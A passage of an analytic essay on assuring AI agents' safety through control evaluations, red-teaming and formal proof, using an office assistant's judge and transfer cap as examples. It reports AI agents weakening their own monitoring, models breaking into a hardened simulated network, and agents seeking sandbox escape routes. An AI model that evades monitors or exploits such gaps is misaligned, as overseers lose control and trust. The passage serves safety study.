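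Even a test that matches deployment perfectly at release can stop matching it when the operator installs a new model. UK AISI's tests of hacking ability show how abrupt the change can be. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

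OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In December 2026 the institute reported that two later OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model fails 12 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 22%. If its successor succeeds in 12 out of 12, the 95% lower limit on the successor's rate is 78%. A limit that is sound for one model may therefore not apply to the next.

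Each success also cost less with the later model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the same budget pays for about two and a half times as many attempts. An operator who assumed a fixed number of attempts would have to raise that number even if the success rate stayed the same.

These results don't measure the risk to a real company. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a setup error gave the models more access than the institute had intended. These conditions all favoured the attacker, but the simulated network may also have been more secure than many real ones, as the National Cyber Security Centre noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The success rate is therefore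 neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate on other networks. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided they all faced the same setup.

The safeguards can also change after the test, usually because the operator retrains the judge or adjusts its threshold. They can even change without the operator's knowledge. For example, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

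### When to test again

A control evaluation covers one combination of model, shield and setting. Salako and Muhammad similarly restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes of environment. Their example of a setting is a city junction with traffic lights, in dry daylight, within a narrow range of speeds and with one version of the software. An equally specific description of the office assistant's setting would list its model, tools, mailbox, judge, threshold and the message it receives after a block.

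A new evaluation is necessary if deployment differs from the test in a way that could give the model a new strategy or make an existing one more likely to work.

| Change | Effect on the old result | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the old one | It may find attacks that the old one could not | Repeat the whole evaluation |
| Better software around the model, or a larger computing budget | The same model may attack more effectively | Repeat the whole evaluation |
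| New tool or new source of data | The model has additional strategies | Run new campaigns that can use it |
| Different judge, threshold or reply to blocked actions | Both the misses and the model's next steps may change | Run new campaigns with the altered shield switched on |
| More copies of the assistant, or more actions per day | The model has more attempts | Recalculate the total risk |

Retesting is still necessary after making the threshold stricter, because the risk over a whole episode can rise. A stricter threshold can't raise the chance of a miss on any single action, but the additional blocks may lead the agent to propose actions it would not otherwise have tried.

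The operator can begin by rerunning the strongest attacks from the previous evaluation, which takes little work. If any of them succeeds, the old limit no longer holds and the shield needs work before any further testing. If they all fail, the operator still needs to run the new campaigns, because the old model produced those attacks.

Some changes will show up only in use. The operator can have people read a random sample of the assistant's e-mails, including those that the judge allowed, and compare the miss rate with the limit from the test. If that limit was 1%, four misses among 100 forbidden e-mails would be a clear warning, since a true rate of 1% would produce four or more less than 2% of the time. A change in the kinds of e-mail the assistant handles can give an earlier warning, before anything has leaked. A program that the agent cannot edit should regularly compare the shield's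 running code and settings with the version the red team tested, to catch unplanned changes.

None of these checks would detect that attackers in general have improved, so the result should also have an expiry date. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. For a planned upgrade, the operator should keep the old assistant until the new evaluation is finished, even if that takes a month.

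## Whether a limit on probability can satisfy a prohibition

Suppose a control evaluation has gone as well as it can, and the operator can justifiably conclude that the office assistant's judge misses at most one forbidden e-mail in 200,000. But the rule was that the assistant *never* sends personal data to an unapproved address. More testing may lower the limit on the miss rate, but it won't show that the judge catches every forbidden e-mail.

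Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute prohibitions. An absolutist theory holds that some acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. This settles what people should do when they know what kind of act they are considering, but not when they are unsure.

### How much risk an absolute rule allows

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how an absolutist might treat uncertainty. The strictest view forbids any act that has a chance of breaking the rule, and almost every act has some chance. Someone forbidden ever to break a promise could do nothing at all, because any act might break a promise they had forgotten. A shield run on this principle would block every e-mail. At the other extreme, the rule could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then it would almost never apply.

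That leaves a rule with a threshold *t*, under which an act is justified only if its probability of breaking the prohibition is below *t* and there is a good enough reason for it. A control evaluation can show compliance only with this kind of rule, because the upper limit it supports on that probability is never zero.

It is hard to justify setting the threshold at any particular value, such as 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from a principle of rational choice. In his example, you have a ticket to a big game, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure, but if you made no promise, the game is the better option. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach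 some. Tarsney argues that choosing the game would then be irrational. Below 50%, this argument no longer rules out the game. The principle gives a reason for the threshold, but no operator would let through an e-mail with a 49% chance of being a leak. Tarsney accepts that serious wrongs may call for a stricter limit.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise an objection that applies wherever the threshold is. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a skier who means to kill, and absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know about the danger. You can't tell which kind they are. Each is innocent with probability *p*, independently of the other, so

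- P(at least one is innocent) = 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

Let *t* be 5% and *p* 4%. Under the theory, you may shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%.

Two acts that are each permitted can be forbidden together because one changes what the other does. In an example of Huemer's, cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off. The skiers have no effect on each other, so it is strange that you may shoot each of them, whatever you do about the other, but not both.

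An absolutist could say that the theory applies only to single acts, and that each shot is within its limit. In reply, Jackson and Smith imagine killing both skiers with one bullet. That one shot carries a 7.84% risk, so the theory forbids it, but it permits killing the same two skiers with two bullets.

### Replies to the argument

One reply counts the risk to each person separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) propose that the threshold should limit the risk of violating any one person's rights. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. (Tarsney lists Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) as another defence of a threshold.)

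Huemer objects that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. The proposal also has absurd results. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He can bomb a building with 500 occupants, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent. Or he can destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, killing a million innocent people. No inhabitant of those cities faces a risk above 10%, so the proposal allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

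Another reply is to keep a running total of the risk, so that the first shot uses up some of what is permitted. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which argues for building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, includes a version of this. The system calculates the expected seriousness of any violation and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit. Small risks round to zero, and the system then weighs ordinary advantages and disadvantages. To stop it from splitting one forbidden risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the risks accumulate.

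Huemer argues that a running total would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if courts punished defendants only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of *t*, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. A running total also has to specify whose acts it includes. If it includes everyone's, a jury must demand stronger proof because other juries have already convicted people. If it includes only one's own, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty next time, while a new juror needs only 95%.

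Tarsney replies that an absolute rule applies to each choice separately, not to the combination. On this view, killing both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if you could have shot either one alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 7.84% risk, and the rule forbids shooting. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks an absolutist's other options are worse.

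Lee-Stronach's proof in *Morality, Uncertainty* shows why some of these difficulties are unavoidable for theories that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. No such theory can at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Small permitted risks can always add up to the same overall risk as a single forbidden act. Lee-Stronach argues that other absolutist theories can avoid this result, but that they need unorthodox rules for choosing under risk.

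Huemer would give up absolute rules. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with finite weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. This requires no threshold, and two equal risks weigh twice as much as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that caps the value of the benefits. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, and killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 units of harm, no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number could justify an act with a nearly 10% chance of doing so.

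### The same problem in an error budget

An error budget is the amount of failure an operator is prepared to accept. The operator can set it for each action, for each episode, or for every copy of the assistant together. Suppose 10,000 offices use the assistant, an episode is one day, and in the worst case each copy makes 100 forbidden attempts a day. If the judge misses each attempt independently with a probability of one in 200,000, the compounding formula gives these results:

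| What the limit covers | Forbidden attempts | Limit on the chance of a leak | Actual chance | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | Yes |
| One assistant for a day | 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% | Yes |
| The whole fleet for a day | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.3% | No |

Every attempt and every assistant is at half its limit, yet the fleet as a whole leaks personal data about five times a day. The miss rate would have to be about one in 100 million for the fleet to meet its own limit. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 300 million trials without a miss.

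A limit on probability per action doesn't restrict how many actions the assistant takes, whereas a limit per episode does. But if an episode is a working day, the limit resets every morning. If the operator instead counted each hour as an episode and kept the same limit, the assistant would be permitted about eight times as much risk over a working day.

A fleet-wide limit closes both gaps, but what one office's assistant may do then depends on how many other offices have an assistant. Huemer raises the same difficulty about juries, though it seems less serious here. Jurors in different trials decide separately, whereas one company chose the model and the judge and decides how many copies to sell, so it can reasonably be held responsible for the total risk.

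Tarsney's view might excuse the company. If the company can switch the assistant on or off in each office separately, it makes 10,000 choices, each with a 0.05% daily risk of a leak. If it can only release the assistant everywhere or nowhere, it makes one choice with a 99.3% daily risk. It is hard to believe that installing 10,000 separate switches would make five leaks a day acceptable.

Limiting the risk to each person, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest, is more attractive but still permits many leaks. Suppose each office holds records on 500 different people and each leak exposes one of them. The fleet then leaks data about roughly 1,800 of the five million people each year, so each person's annual risk is about 0.04%. A limit of 0.1% per person per year would allow this. Over ten years, each person's risk is nearly 0.4%, even though the risk in each year is within the limit.

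The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large institutions can't avoid imposing some risks of this kind, and cites Hansson's principle that a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. A patient may benefit if a clinic's assistant answers e-mails faster, but someone whose records are with an opponent's lawyers probably doesn't benefit if the lawyers' assistant does.

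Even a fleet-wide limit can allow many leaks at once if the copies fail together. Suppose that on one day in 2,000, a shared fault lets one leak through in every office, and that the judge otherwise misses nothing. The average is still five leaks a day, and each assistant's daily risk is still 0.05%. But the chance of any leak in the fleet on a given day is now also 0.05%, well within the 1% limit, even though a bad day brings 10,000 leaks. An operator who cares about the number of leaks needs to limit the expected number as well as the chance of any leak. Barrington rounds expected seriousness instead of probability for a similar reason, since a small chance of killing a billion people is worse than the same chance of killing one.

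Operators can also pass a limit by dividing up the violations. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two commanders who want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. They ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so the test is forbidden. If the second commander's missile goes astray, it will hit either a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Each has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so that commander ignores both possibilities and fires. Similarly, a shield with a 0.4% chance of leaking medical data fails a limit of 0.3%, but might pass if the operator applied the limit separately to diagnoses and prescriptions.

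### Whether a proof differs only in degree

A proof also leaves some probability of a violation, because its assumptions may be false. Suppose an assessor assigns a 1% chance that the proof of the transfer cap rests on a false assumption. The judge's risk for one assistant over a day is 0.05%, so the tested rule looks safer than the proved one. If the 1% is compatible with a prohibition, it seems arbitrary to say that the 0.05% isn't.

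Neither kind of evidence gives certainty, as the objection says, but the two risks have different sources. If the proof's assumptions are true, nothing the agent does can break the cap. With the judge, every forbidden e-mail the agent writes is another chance of a leak. The risk with the proof is at most the chance that an assumption is false, so it stays at 1% or less however many attempts the agent makes. The risk with the judge reaches 1% after about 2,000 attempts and 99.3% after a million. The tested shield is therefore less risky in one office on one day, but the proved one is less risky across the fleet. At that scale, the operator of the tested shield can't claim to be merely taking a chance, because in the worst case a leak tomorrow is almost certain.

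A limit on the worst-case failure probability holds for a single attempt whatever the agent chooses, but the agent still decides how often to try. The operator can take away much of that choice by permanently shutting down any assistant caught trying to leak data. Each assistant's total risk is then about one in 200,000, and the fleet's is about 5%, even if every copy tries. However, someone must be able to tell a real attempt from a false block, or the operator will soon shut down most of the honest assistants too.

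If one of the proof's assumptions is false, it is probably false in every office at once, and a capable agent may discover and exploit this. An agent that can change the shield's code or settings could even make a true assumption false. The proof therefore rules out violations caused by the agent's choices only while its assumptions are true and the agent cannot alter them.

Some philosophers deny that probability is all that matters. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes risk as probability from risk based on what is normal. A judge known to miss one leak in 200,000 is working normally when it misses one. If more money leaves the account than a proved cap allows, something abnormal has happened, such as a compiler error. On the second view of risk, the two shields could impose different kinds of risk even if the probabilities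 were equal.

For an operator who accepts Huemer's finite weights, the source of a risk matters only if it changes the expected harm. Many office rules seem to carry finite weight, since employers already accept that their staff will occasionally send an e-mail to the wrong person. The operator can then compare five leaks a day with a 1% chance that the transfer cap fails in every office, and the proved shield won't necessarily have the lower expected harm.

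## Dividing a safety argument between proof and test

The office assistant's safety case needs both a proof, for the transfer cap, and a control evaluation, for the personal-data rule. Suppose the operator wants to claim that no forbidden transfer or e-mail takes effect in one office on one day. The cap holds if the proof's assumptions are true, and the risk of a leak over *H* attempts is at most *H* × *b* if the judge's miss rate is at most *b*. Either of these conditions may be false, so

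- P(a forbidden action takes effect) ≤ P(an assumption of the proof is false) + P(the limit *b* is wrong) + *H* × *b*

With 100 attempts and a limit of one miss in 200,000, the last term is 0.05%. The other two terms are usually much larger, and testing can reduce both. Moon and Varshney leave a theorem combining their guarantee with statistical ones to future work, but an operator can already use this sum.

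### What a failed attack adds to each premise

The proof of the transfer cap covers every sequence of transfers, so a red team that proposes transfers for a week and never exceeds the cap adds nothing to the theorem. But the attacks also test the software around the theorem. They give some evidence that the parser reads amounts correctly, that the compiled code behaves as the proof assumes, and that the running total survives a restart. Testers should therefore choose inputs that are likely to expose faults in those parts rather than in the arithmetic, which the proof already covers.

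Effect exclusivity, the assumption that the assistant can act only through the interface the shield checks, has no proof, so a failed attack can add a lot of evidence for it. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that another route exists at 10%, and a red-team campaign would find such a route 80% of the time. A red team can't use a route that doesn't exist, so *q*₀, the chance of success against an acceptable system, is zero. One failed campaign lowers the 10% to 2.2%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 0.4%. A single success shows that the assumption is false, and the operator must close the route and test again. As with any campaign, the 80% has to hold for routes that the deployed model could find.

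The attacks are the main evidence about the judge. Failed campaigns make a weak judge less likely, and clean trials of the red team's best strategy lower the limit *b*. If the red team searched badly, the safety argument has no theorem about the judge to rely on instead.

A failed attack may add nothing to confidence in the specification. If the scorer counts only transfers that break the cap as written, a red team scores zero even if it empties the account by paying many recipients within the cap. The operator can avoid this by asking people to judge each outcome against what the user wanted.

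Reviewers can also test the specification directly. One way is to disable part of the program and run the verifier again, as Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. If a reviewer deletes the line that adds each transfer to the daily total and the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require a correct total.

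The other is to try to prove something that should follow from the specification. The office assistant's user might expect that no more than $5,000 can leave the account in a day. A reviewer who tries to prove this from the cap will fail, because the cap doesn't limit the number of recipients, and so will find the gap before any money moves.

### What testers found in verified software

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program correctly. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading code and running tests.

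| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server discarded its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |
| Specification | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
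| Verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree | 0 | |

The parts that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests these parts but not the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, because testers can skip the code it covers.

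Fonseca and colleagues explain the absence of protocol bugs by a kind of redundancy. A verified component can violate a verified property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another mistake that hides it. They demonstrated this on IronFleet by changing seven lines, which switched off its handling of repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. The original handled repeated requests correctly, so the gap in the specification had caused no failure. (IronFleet's developers didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of what the system should guarantee.)

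Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. One crash happened in code generated from a verified function, which ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use. When a shield crashes, the payment tool receives no verdict. This inconveniences the user if the tool then refuses the payment, but if it goes ahead, payments can exceed the cap despite the proof.

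Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran a similar test on compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

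One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for much of its translation. Six of its bugs silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part that handles the source code before the proved translation begins. Another two came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, a separate tool, caught those errors. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. In the middle stage, where compilers optimise code, they found bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time.

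This clean result is unusually informative because the other compilers served as positive controls. The same generator had found bugs in the same stage of each of them, so it would probably have found similar bugs in CompCert if there were any. The evidence from Fonseca and colleagues is weaker in this respect because nobody measured how often their search would catch a protocol bug. They found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports for four unverified systems, but those reports came from the systems' public issue trackers, not from their search. They also warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

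Even with positive controls, a clean result covers only the kinds of bug the generator can reach. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, other techniques found large numbers of them. Csmith's programs had never exercised the parts of the compilers that contained those bugs. CompCert's proof, if its assumptions hold, also covers optimisations that Csmith's programs never trigger.

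The tests also influenced what developers proved next. Partly in response to the reports from Yang and colleagues, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to include some of the tricky conversions between number types. Similarly, if a red team keeps finding faults in a shield's parser, the parser is a good candidate for the operator's next proof.

### Where the ranking of guarantees holds

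Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that testers tried, a distributional guarantee covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal guarantee covers every possible action. In their notation, where *S* is the set of scenarios covered,

- *S*(empirical) ⊆ *S*(distributional) ⊆ *S*(universal)

They put red-teaming and ordinary sandboxes at the lowest level and their own containment theorem at the highest.

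This order is right when the property and the boundary are both fixed. For example, if the property is the transfer cap and the boundary is the payment tool's interface, the theorem already covers every input a red team could send.

But a red team that attacks the whole deployed assistant also tests the parser, the operating system and the connection to the bank. Some of its attacks never pass through the modelled interface, so the test covers scenarios that the proof does not. The 16 bugs in the three verified systems all lay outside what the proofs guaranteed, and the tests that found them come below those proofs in the ranking.

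A test can also cover cases that a proof doesn't. For example, a conformal certificate for the learned judge covers only leaks like the operator's examples, but a test can include an e-mail worded to get past the judge.

For rules about meaning, there is usually no guarantee at the highest level. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting what the model writes. The personal-data rule also requires interpretation, so the operator has no universal guarantee to compare with the red team's result.

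Moon and Varshney recognise much of this. They list three sources of failure in a deployed system: an unfinished refinement proof, an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, and a policy that omits something its users wanted. Dafny, the proof checker, detects only the unfinished proof. Finding the other two takes testing and review. Moon and Varshney recommend red-teaming all necessary components of a safety-critical system alongside verification.

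### How doubts add up

A safety case with many premises needs very high confidence in each. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small part of an argument about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would notice a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five more, and a shutdown within another day. Each step had its own evidence and a supporting assumption, and one further assumption connected the steps, for a total of seven components.

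Barrett and colleagues combined the components in two ways. If *pᵢ* is the confidence in component *i*, then

- sum of doubts: overall confidence ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)
- product: overall confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇, if the components are independent

To reach 95% overall with equal confidence in each of the seven components, each needs about 99.3%, whether the confidences are multiplied or the doubts are added. With less optimistic figures, including 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack in time, multiplying the confidences gave 20% and adding the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. A full safety case has far more than seven components. With 50, adding the doubts would require 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

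Barrett and colleagues wrongly say that the sum also assumes independence. The chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the components' separate chances of failing, however those failures are related. The sum is therefore safer for an assessor who doesn't know whether the premises share a cause of error.

The effect of a shared cause of failure depends on how the argument uses its premises. When every premise is necessary, it's better for the failures to coincide. Suppose a claim needs all seven components and each carries a 5% doubt. Adding the doubts gives a total of 35%, and treating them as independent gives about 30%. If the only thing that could make any component fail is a single mistake that would make all seven fail together, the total is 5%.

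When two lines of argument support the same claim and either would be enough, assuming that their errors are independent can understate the doubt. Suppose the case for effect exclusivity rests on a red-team campaign that failed to disprove it and, separately, on an engineers' review of the network. Each line has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if the red team and the engineers worked from the same diagram, there might be a 5% chance that it omits a connection and makes both lines wrong. With each line's total doubt still at 10%, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5.3%. The second line then cuts the doubt roughly in half, rather than by the factor of ten that independence would give.

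Yang and colleagues offer some evidence about when errors coincide. Their method could miss a bug if several compilers made the same mistake, and they mention an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared many errors. But they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program, and they suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. So two teams may need to use different methods as well as work separately.

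The redundancy that protected the verified protocols depends on the program and the specification not sharing mistakes. If one language model writes both, it may make the same mistake in each, and the proof will still pass.

An assessor of the office assistant might start with doubts like these:

| Premise | Main evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checking code obeys the cap and the address list as written | Proof | 0.1% |
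| The running program matches the one in the proof | Tests of the parser and compiled code | 1% |
| The assistant has no other route to the outside world | Failed attacks | 2.2% |
| The written rules match what the user wants | Review | 3% |
| The limit on the judge's miss rate is right | Control evaluation | 10% |
| The judge misses nothing in 100 attempts | The limit itself | 0.05% |

The doubts sum to about 16%, so the assessor can be at least 84% confident that nothing forbidden happens that day. Removing the last 0.1% of doubt about the proof would barely change this figure, while halving the doubt about the control evaluation would raise it by five percentage points. The assessor should also report the two rules separately. Transfers don't depend on the judge, so the confidence that no forbidden transfer occurs is about 94%.

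These figures are more useful for deciding what to work on next than for authorising a deployment. Barrett and colleagues point out that adding a premise to a safety case always lowers the calculated confidence, even if the premise was already an unstated assumption, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. They also cite a warning from Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, that absolute figures of this kind need caution and are best suited to less critical systems.

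### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety arguments to rely much more on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee is quantitative, so it can put an upper bound on the probability of harm when harm can't be ruled out.

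The water-tank shield has all three components on a small scale. Its abstraction of the tank is the world model, its rules are the specification, and the algorithm that finds the safe states serves as the verifier. Supporters can also point to how engineers make other dangerous machines safe. Moon and Varshney give the example of a nuclear reactor whose control rods fall by gravity when active control is lost. The rods work whatever went wrong with the controls, and a proof that covers every action an agent could take is attractive for a similar reason.

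Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model or the specification for an agent that acts among people. Two flow rates are enough to describe the water tank, but a model that predicts the effects of an e-mail would have to cover what its reader infers from it and does next. Anyone writing a formal definition of personal data would have to decide whether each indirect hint counts. If developers instead train a model to make these predictions, they have to measure how often it is wrong, and the guarantee then depends on test results, much as the judge's guarantee does.

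Moon and Varshney avoid part of this objection by modelling only the agent's interface. They argue that many of the most serious failures have to pass through it, including irreversible payments, destructive changes to files, copying a model's weights to an outside computer and tampering with monitoring. For these harms, designers need effect exclusivity but not a model of human society. The critics' objection still fully applies to harms that depend on what a message means, such as manipulating its reader.

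Testing also requires human judgement. One researcher who has worked on control evaluations concluded that they rest on many judgement calls. The dispute is therefore partly about which judgements people can make well. Reviewing a seven-line policy is easier than estimating how well a red team searched, but making that estimate may be easier than writing a trustworthy model of an office and everyone who corresponds with it.

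### Practice in 2026

Developers have begun to use safety cases for systems whose safety only tests can support. After two of its coding agents weakened internal monitoring, OpenAI planned to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to automatically end any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the workload. How much protection it gives depends on who decides whether a safety case is good enough.

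OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an ongoing test of something close to effect exclusivity. During research, the company runs its models in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a network cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, so the attackers are about as capable as the models the sandboxes must contain. OpenAI also says that a July incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

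The US standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued similar guidance on 16 October 2026, with ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and design their controls accordingly.

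An assessor who accepts this should start with more than 10% doubt about effect exclusivity. Suppose the assessor starts at 50%, and a campaign that had an 80% chance of finding another route, if one exists, finds none. The doubt then falls to about 17%. Bringing it below 1% takes three such campaigns, all independent and all finding nothing.

The agencies also advise operators to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations, which makes effect exclusivity easier to test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says operators should test the controls before use by having people and AI systems attack them, and should work with independent auditors. After an incident, operators should check that the monitors, logs, permitted destinations and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

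The guidance restricts AI red teams to cases where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. This is prudent, but it limits what a test can show. An attack on the complete, connected system gives the best evidence about gaps in a proof's assumptions, but it is also the most likely to do damage if it succeeds. Operators of critical systems may therefore have to test a copy and argue that it resembles the original.

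### When proofs become cheap

The expense and labour of proof have been one of the main reasons to look for a substitute. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Moon and Varshney say that formal verification has long been limited by the manual work it requires, and that Dalrymple and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to their programme.

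Language models are removing much of that work. In Moon and Varshney's experiments, models wrote the specifications, models and proofs for a small agent framework using between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens per run. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Even at $25 per million tokens, the most expensive run would cost $85, far less than a red-team campaign that occupies several people for a month. Proofs for larger frameworks will cost more because more kinds of action require more proof cases. But expense is no longer a plausible reason to skip proving something like the transfer cap.

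The specification is no easier to check when proofs take less work. Moon and Varshney's pipeline produced a safety property that was vacuously true and passed all its automatic checks, so someone still has to read the rules and think about what they leave out. If proofs come to take almost no work, this review may become the largest part of the effort.

The lower cost also doesn't help directly with the personal-data rule, which lacks a proof because nobody can state it precisely. But it gives the operator a reason to redesign the assistant so that a program can check more of its conduct against rules. For example, the assistant could write freely to approved addresses and choose from a few fixed replies for everyone else, with no attachments. If neither the replies nor the choice among them reveals anything personal, a short program can enforce the rule exactly, and the operator no longer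 needs a judge for it. The assistant then can't answer a new customer's question in its own words. Some offices would accept that limit, but others will still need the control evaluation.
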